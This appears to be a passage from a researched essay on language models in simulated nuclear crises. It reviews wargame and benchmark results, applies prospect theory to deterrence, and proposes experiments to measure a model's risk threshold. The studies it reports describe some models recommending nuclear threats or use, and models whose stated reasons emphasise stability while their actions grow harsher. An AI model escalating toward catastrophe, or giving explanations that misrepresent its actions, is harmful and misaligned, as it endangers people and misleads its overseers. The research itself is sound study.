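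The results from Jensen and colleagues make the list of options a less likely cause of nuclear use. The models they tested also chose from a list that included nuclear use, but they were not instructed to win. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of the answers from ERNIE 4.5 and 23% of those from GLM-4.7.

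To check the list itself, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some questions and let the models propose something else. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers about other topics, such as arms control. Only one of their 40 proposals included a nuclear element. Most of the proposals were versions of a listed action with conditions attached, such as talks backed by pressure.

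A model's answers about escalation may also be a poor guide to its answers on other nuclear questions. All eight models almost always advised states against building nuclear weapons, but GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected arms control agreements about 70% of the time. Scale AI built the benchmark with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The company's summary, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), cautions against using the results to rank models and adds that differences between models could reflect bias or legitimate differences between the scenarios.

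The rules of a game can also affect how it ends. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, which his scoring system makes likely. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes another set of AI simulations in which stalemates and pauses were common and nuclear strikes were usually limited.

The goal of winning has the most support of the three explanations. It accounts for the absence of concessions, GPT-5.2's behavior on the last turn and the change in League and Dawson's game. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 stayed so passive when it was losing games that had no deadline, since those games used the same scoring system. The models must also differ in how much risk they will accept to win, or in how well they judge what winning requires.

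### What models have read about nuclear strategy

Panda and Reddie attribute language models' escalation to their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and the records of those meetings seldom become training data.

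The training texts could explain why the models write so fluently about resolve and credibility. They explain less well why the same model behaves differently from one game to the next, because GPT-5.2 had the same training when it played with a deadline and without one. The texts may supply the arguments for escalation, while the goal and the deadline determine when a model uses them.

Panda and Reddie also object to treating games between language models as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, and that a game without people can only provide information about the models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how human leaders would behave, but it is a weaker objection to using them to study how a language model would respond to a threat or what it would advise. League and Dawson argue that AI systems will increasingly take part in strategic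 decisions and that researchers should therefore study them as players.

Researchers warn that repeating a game many times makes the results more precise but doesn't remove the model's biases. They need to compare the results with evidence from outside the model, and no one has data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war.

For less extreme crises, people can provide that comparison. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that MBA students had received in four simulations. Three were about tensions over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire. In each round, the players chose one economic, one security and one political action for each country or organization.

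In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. The researchers rated the severity of each action on a six-level scale. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalating as a crisis develops is not unique to language models. The models' explanations emphasized stability and cooperation even as their actions became harsher, so a model's stated reasons may make it seem milder than it is.

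The low agreement is hard to interpret because the comparison uses 63 student decisions from the first round and 45 from the second, and it doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

### An experiment that would measure critical risk

None of these studies measures a risk parameter. Solopova and colleagues use "risk calibration" to mean the severity of the chosen actions, and the values on Payne's ladder also describe how forceful an action is. A player can choose a forceful action because it accepts a high risk of punishment or because it thinks punishment is unlikely.

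A model that attacks when the true chance of retaliation is 20% may have a critical risk of 30% and know the odds, or it may have a critical risk of 10% and believe the chance is only 5%. In the tournament, the models' predictions of their opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 to 149 points on the ladder, and GPT-5.2 tended to expect milder actions than its opponents took. The prompts also specified how tolerant of risk the models' characters were, so a bold action could reflect the assigned character rather than the model's own risk preferences.

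A better experiment would keep the crisis but state the odds and the outcomes. The model leads a country that can seize a province or hold back, with the payoffs from the base example. The prompt gives the chance of punishment and specifies that a random draw decides whether it happens, so the model doesn't have to guess whether the threatener is bluffing. The prompt assigns no personality to the leader.

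The researchers would vary the chance of punishment from 0% to 90%, with most values between 2% and 30%. As with the money gambles, they would repeat each question and fit the logistic choice rule to the answers. The answers at 0% would show how often the model acts without a threat, a baseline the tournament lacked, and those at 90% would show how often it acts regardless of the danger.

For a model with a β of 0.22, the share of answers in favor of acting falls by about 5.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of risk near the threshold. If β is already known from other questions, 100 answers near the threshold would therefore be enough to estimate the critical risk to within about 2 percentage points.

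The researchers could then change one feature at a time to test the explanations:

| Explanation | Change to the scenario | Expected effect on the critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives little weight to catastrophe | The punishment destroys a city instead of a military base | Hardly falls |
| The model takes more risk when it is losing | The prompt describes holding back as a loss of 10, with the same final outcomes | Rises |
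| The goal of winning causes escalation | The prompt adds an instruction to win the dispute | Rises |
| Deadlines matter beyond the chances they remove | The prompt says that this is the last turn, with the same outcomes | Rises |
| Training texts favor escalation | Researchers train a copy of the model on accounts of restraint | Falls |

For the comparison between a base and a city, the prompt would describe the punishment without assigning it points. Otherwise the model could answer using arithmetic alone, regardless of what the points stand for.

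The experiment could then use a full game with a scripted opponent. At random moments, the opponent would either make a threat or say nothing, and the difference in the model's next action would show the effect of the threat. Before acting, the model would estimate the chance that the opponent would carry out the threat. If a model with a measured critical risk of 10% puts that chance at 5% and acts, the threat has failed because the model doesn't believe it. If the model puts the chance at 40% and still acts, the critical risk measured in a single decision doesn't apply in the game.

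## What the measured patterns imply for threats of catastrophe

Political scientists who applied prospect theory to threats concluded that a leader who hopes to gain something is easier to deter than one who is trying to avoid or recover a loss. Measurements suggest that this difference is smaller for language models, which affects how large a threat has to be and what else a threatener can do to make it work.

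### Targets that are trying to recover a loss

As Levy explained in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (2008), a state that has lost territory usually sees a warning not to take it back as an attempt to impose a loss, and it accepts more risk to resist. Leaders in trouble at home may also see themselves as losing, even if their state has lost no territory, because they need a foreign success to restore their popularity. Levy also expects threats to fail against a state that foresees its own decline and is considering a preventive war.

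*Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* points out that expected utility gives no general reason for compellence to be harder than deterrence. In the base example, a target that follows expected value has a critical risk of 10% whether it must give up the chance of a prize worth 10 (deterrence) or hand over a possession worth 10 (compellence). For a target with the human value curve, the critical risk is 6.0% for the prize and 13.2% for the possession.

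Other scholars have built this into formal models. In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, Berejikian (2002) reworked three standard deterrence games using prospect theory and found causes of deterrence failure that contradict the usual view. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* compares expected value with prospect theory in a bargaining model and considers four types of reference point. Having several to choose from is also a weakness, because an analyst can explain almost any past decision by picking the reference point that fits it.

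The historical evidence also bears less directly on the targets of threats than it seems to. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examines 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against unfair trade practices. American policymakers were more resolute when trying to prevent a loss than when seeking a gain. But the United States applied the pressure in all 100 disputes, so the finding concerns the side making the threat and provides little evidence about the target's resolve.

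O'Neill (1998, *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*) lists Levy and Jervis (1992, *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion*) among the scholars who had second thoughts about prospect theory. Levy's main concern was that people in laboratories face simpler and more structured choices than national leaders do. This is less of a problem with language models, since researchers can present the same model with a detailed crisis hundreds of times.

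### What a promise can replace

If a target fears losing something, a threatener can offer to reduce the loss. In *Threats and Promises*, which draws mainly on German diplomacy before the First World War, Davis argues that promises work best on potential aggressors who want to avoid a loss.

In the base example, suppose the threatener promises something worth 5 if the target holds back, such as access to part of the disputed waters. A target that sees itself as losing now loses 5 by refraining instead of 10, and its critical risk falls from 13.2% to (5/100)^0.88, or 7.2%. If the same target saw the prize as a possible gain, the promise would lower its critical risk from 6.0% to 2.8%. The promise therefore reduces the risk the threatener has to create by 6 percentage points against the losing target and by about 3 against the other, though the proportional reductions are similar.

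A promise can accompany a threat. Levy cites Alexander George's account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy was willing to make substantial concessions but thought he first had to make threats to show he was serious. George believed that diplomacy without threats would have been more likely to lead to military action.

Payne's tournament did not vary whether a threat came with a promise, so it can't show whether combining the two works on language models. For a model that follows expected value, the promise should lower the critical risk from 10% to 5%, whichever reference point the model uses.

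### When more deaths add little

A threatener might try to make a catastrophe more frightening by making it larger. This works only if the target regards two million deaths as much worse than 100,000.

Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Participants could continue the ground war or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die in the ground war, and told some participants that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and others 2 million.

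Across all versions, 31.6% supported the smaller strike and 27.6% the larger one. Twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only 4 percentage points. American deaths had a far larger effect, since support for the strike that would kill 100,000 people was 13.8% when the article didn't mention them and 50% when it predicted 40,000.

The researchers attribute the weak response to Iranian deaths partly to psychic numbing, in which people's emotional response grows less than proportionally with the number of victims. If leaders were equally numb to deaths among their own citizens, threatening a larger catastrophe would add little deterrence. For example, if a punishment 20 times as large as the one in the base example felt only twice as bad, the critical risk would fall from 10% to 5.3%, compared with 0.6% for a target that counted the whole loss.

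The survey did not test that case, because the victims were enemy civilians, the scenario mentioned no retaliation, and both options had stated outcomes instead of probabilities. It measured how Americans weigh their soldiers' lives against foreign civilians' lives, not how they respond to a risk of nuclear war. It does suggest that if a threatener applies pressure by killing soldiers, the target's public may become more willing to use nuclear weapons.

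The options people saw first also affected their support for a strike. The researchers later offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using either weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. Some of this rise reflects people who would have accepted the smaller strike from the start. But among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support was 32.2% once both were available, so considering the larger strike first seems to have added about 8 percentage points. A government that asks an AI system to draft its options could be influenced in the same way.

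### Four targets and an 8% threat

The experiments and theories suggest four kinds of target that a threatener might face. In the table, each target can gain 10 or lose 90, and none overweights or underweights probabilities.

| Target | Value curve and reference point | Critical risk | Response to an 8% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value | Straight, λ = 1, reference point 0 | 10% | Acts |
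| Mildly loss-averse | Straight, λ = 1.5, reference point 0 | 6.9% | Refrains |
| Loss-averse at the human estimate | Straight, λ = 2.25, reference point 0 | 4.7% | Refrains |
| Sees itself as losing | Exponent 0.88, any λ, reference point 10 | 13.2% | Acts |

The same threat deters only the two loss-averse targets. Most of the recent models in Marks and Vollberg's coin tosses belong near the top row, with critical risks of 9.0% to 9.8% if their value curves are straight. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-32B had a λ of about 1.5, but both estimates are unreliable. The last row describes a target with a human-like value curve. If a model with a straight curve sees itself as losing, its critical risk rises only to 10%.

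Two of these responses would change under other plausible assumptions. If the mildly loss-averse target had the human exponent of 0.88, its critical risk would be 8.8%, and it would act. If the losing target also gave small probabilities as much extra weight as people do, its critical risk would fall to 6.6%, and it would refrain. So a threatener shouldn't choose 8% just because it lies between two rows of the table.

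### Choosing a threat without knowing the target

Suppose the threatener considers the four targets equally likely. As in the earlier example from Schelling's model, it gains 10 if the target complies and loses 90 if it has to carry out the punishment, and 20% of threats fail whatever their size. The next table shows what happens as the threatener raises the chance of punishment.

| Threatened chance of punishment | Targets it can deter | Overall chance of punishment | Threatener's expected payoff |
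|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Loss-averse at the human estimate | 4.0% | −1.6 |
| 8% | Both loss-averse targets | 4.8% | −0.3 |
| 11% | All except the losing target | 4.4% | 2.0 |
| 14% | All four | 2.8% | 5.5 |
| 30% | All four | 6.0% | 2.6 |

For example, a threat with an 8% chance of punishment deters the target in half of the 80% of cases where the threat's size matters, or 40% of all cases. In the other 60%, the target acts and faces that 8% chance, so the overall chance of punishment is 4.8%.

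If punishment means war, the 14% threat leads to war less often than the 8% threat, because fewer targets defy it. Raising the threat above 14% deters no additional targets and only makes failed threats more dangerous.

Preparing for a losing target can be worthwhile even if one is unlikely. If the threatener were certain that the target was one of the other three, an 11% threat would be best, with a payoff of 6.0. But a 14% threat is better once the chance of a losing target exceeds about 3.4%. The threshold is this low because, in this example, threatening slightly too much reduces the payoff only a little, while threatening too little fails to secure compliance and still risks war.

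This advice depends on how much war would harm the threatener. The 14% threat has an expected payoff of 8 minus 2.8% of that harm. If the harm is above about 286, or roughly 29 times the value of compliance, making no threat is better, even though the threat would deter all four targets whenever its size affected their choice. A nuclear war could easily do more harm than that.

The calculation also assumes that the danger disappears when the target complies. A military alert or a naval blockade can cause a war by accident before anyone has defied the threat. Suppose that complying leaves one-tenth of the danger in place. A 15% threat then carries a 1.5% risk of war even when it succeeds, and the overall chance of war is

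0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.2%

Over ten such crises, the chance of at least one war would be about 35%.

The danger that remains after compliance also makes complying less attractive. The critical risk rises from 10% to 11% for the expected-value target and from 13.2% to 14.4% for the losing one, so the 14% threat no longer deters all four targets. If nearly all the danger remained, the target would have little reason to comply. A target that feared attack might also respond to the higher risk by striking first, as in Ellsberg's model.

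A threatener can use a smaller threat if it also makes a promise. If it offers every target the concession worth 5 and the danger disappears on compliance, an 8% threat is enough for all four, and the overall chance of war falls from 2.8% to 1.6%. If war is a loss of 90, this is better than the 14% threat as long as the threatener loses less than about 1.3 by making the concession. A pledge not to invade a country might meet that condition if the threatener has no plan to invade.

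The threatener could also make punishment more severe instead of more likely. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment influences people's behavior most. Laboratory estimates for people suggest that severity matters more in the range considered here. Doubling a loss makes it feel 1.84 times as bad, while raising its probability from 8% to 16% increases its weight by a factor of only 1.51. For an expected-value target, the two changes are almost equivalent. Tyler's finding would fit a target that weights probabilities accurately but is less sensitive to each additional loss. The finding may not apply to war, however, because would-be offenders can see many other people escape or receive punishment.

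Tyler adds that deterrence takes a lot of resources for small gains in compliance, and that other approaches can work at least as well. This is another reason to consider a promise before increasing the danger.

### Whether a target has to feel fear

After Payne published his tournament, some commentators argued that AI systems may undermine deterrence because they don't fear nuclear war as people do. Tong Zhao, a visiting scholar at Princeton University, thought the problem might go beyond a lack of fear, according to TechSpot, or a lack of emotion, according to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "AI models may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them," and adds that such systems could weaken mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will strike first if both expect to be destroyed.

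The loss-aversion estimates give this argument some support, because a threatener who assumed human loss aversion would have to roughly double the risk to deter a model with a λ near 1.

But a large enough loss can deter even a model that maximizes expected value, provided that the loss matters to its goal. Zhao's remark about stakes is more persuasive than the simpler claim about fear because it also covers a model whose goal ignores deaths. Two results give Zhao's remark some support. Players began using nuclear weapons in League and Dawson's game once one side had an explicit goal, and models rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which did not tell them to win. Neither study measured how much weight a model gives to the destruction of a city.

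The comparison with people also assumes that emotion restrains them. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, concern for American soldiers made participants more willing to kill Iranian civilians. Participants who supported punitive policies at home, such as the death penalty, were also much more likely to support a nuclear strike. Fear of nuclear war may still restrain leaders, but anger and the wish to protect their own side can counteract that fear. Threatening a larger catastrophe might be more effective against a model that counted every death equally than against a leader who had become numb to large death tolls.

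James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen, warned that AI agents could amplify each other's responses. He also suggested that AI could strengthen deterrence by making threats seem more credible.

A threat's credibility can determine whether it deters. A target with a critical risk of 10% acts if it puts the chance of punishment at 5%, but refrains if it learns that an automated system will respond and raises its estimate to 12%. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. But that loss of control also makes the threats harder to withdraw after a misunderstanding. The advantage disappears if automatic punishment causes more wars than the added credibility prevents.

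These experiments concern people who receive a threat from a machine. In Payne's tournament, models received the threats, and the threatener's record of following through made little visible difference to how they responded.

The evidence for mutual amplification is similarly limited. Claude's games against a copy of itself went very differently from GPT-5.2's. To show that the models amplified each other, researchers would have to compare these games with games in which each model faced an opponent whose moves did not depend on its own.

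### Whether predictability makes deterrence easier

A more hopeful argument is that a target guided by expected value is easier to deter because a threatener can calculate its response. The best support comes from Ge and colleagues' lottery experiments, in which commercial reasoning models chose consistently and stayed close to expected value.

Consistency can make up for a lack of caution. A perfectly consistent expected-value target refrains whenever the risk is above 10%. Now take a target with a λ of 2.25 and the β of 0.22 from the earlier example. It refrains half the time at 4.7%, but the threatener needs a risk of

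4.7% + 2.94 / (0.22 × 212.5) = 11.0%

to reduce failures to 5%. Here 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, the odds of success at that failure rate, and 212.5 is the gain plus 2.25 times the loss. If β is only 0.1, the required risk rises to 18.6%. The consistent target is easier to deter than the loss-averse one whenever the latter's β is below about 0.26.

However, this comparison assumes that the gain of 10 and the loss of 90 are known. In a real crisis, the threatener has to learn what the target is trying to achieve, and even a perfectly consistent target will surprise an opponent that misjudges its goals. Such a mistake might explain why GPT-5.2's escalation near a deadline surprised its opponents in Payne's tournament.

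O'Neill raises a more basic difficulty, arguing that it is meaningless to call a leader risk-averse or risk-seeking in the economist's sense unless the stakes can be measured on a scale with equal steps. Expected value has a clear meaning for money because the step from $2 to $3 equals the step from $5 to $6. A crisis usually involves a mixture of territory, lives, reputation and alliances, which have no such common scale.

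Even when outcomes have a numerical scale, whether someone appears risk-averse or risk-seeking can depend on which scale the analyst chooses. O'Neill describes an investor with $10,000 to leave untouched for ten years. The investor's utility function makes an even chance of earning 10% or 20% a year as good as a certain 15.4%. The gamble's average rate is 15%, so the investor appears risk-seeking when outcomes are measured as annual rates. In dollars after ten years, the certain rate produces about $41,900 and the gamble produces an average of about $43,900, so the same investor appears risk-averse.

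This also affects the four targets. Even if a model maximizes expected value in decisions about money, we can't infer from that how it will compare a province with a war. But measuring critical risk doesn't require a common scale for the two outcomes. A researcher can describe both, vary the probability of war, and record the probability at which the model switches from acting to refraining. O'Neill's objection is therefore a reason to measure the threshold with the crisis itself rather than predict it from money gambles.

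Predictability helps if the threatener knows the target's goal and the operator has not changed the model or its instructions. A threatener that has only seen the model choose between lotteries doesn't know its goal or whether the operator has made such changes.

### Whether to avoid describing compliance as a loss

Prospect theory suggests that a threatener could easily strengthen a threat by describing holding back as keeping something instead of losing something. For example, it could tell the target "you will keep the eight districts you hold" and not mention the two the target would have to give up.

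For a target with the human value curve, the 8% threat would work if the wording moved the reference point all the way from 10 to 0, but not if it moved it only halfway. For a model with an almost straight value curve, even the full move to 0 would barely lower the critical risk.

The framing experiments by Chandramouli and Gernand offer the clearest support. Every model they tested took fewer gambles when the wording described gains. Payne also found this shift in two stories about armed confrontation. He found little relationship between how often models calculated expected values and how strongly the wording affected them, so someone making a threat can't assume that a model that calculates expected values will ignore the wording.

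But the options had equal or similar expected values, so these results don't show that wording would deter a model for which acting was clearly better. The human evidence is also open to dispute. Payne cites studies by Mandel in which the framing effect in the disease problem largely disappeared after accounting for how people interpret the numbers. Someone who reads "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved" has a good reason to prefer that option.

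The proposal also assumes that the threatener controls the target's reference point. Levy's account of lost territory suggests that it often can't, because a government that has wanted a province back for years will keep judging outcomes against the old border, however the threat is worded. A language model has no such memory of its own, but its operator can put the history in the prompt. The target's staff may also rewrite the threat before the model sees it and describe compliance as a humiliating loss.

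A threatener that tries this should use gain wording only for restraint, which it may make more attractive. It should still describe the punishment as a loss, because stating the chance of failure usually made the models' advice more cautious in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. For example, the message could tell the target what it will keep if it holds back and how likely punishment is if it acts. Researchers could test this combination by adding both versions of the message to a crisis with stated odds and measuring whether the critical risk falls.
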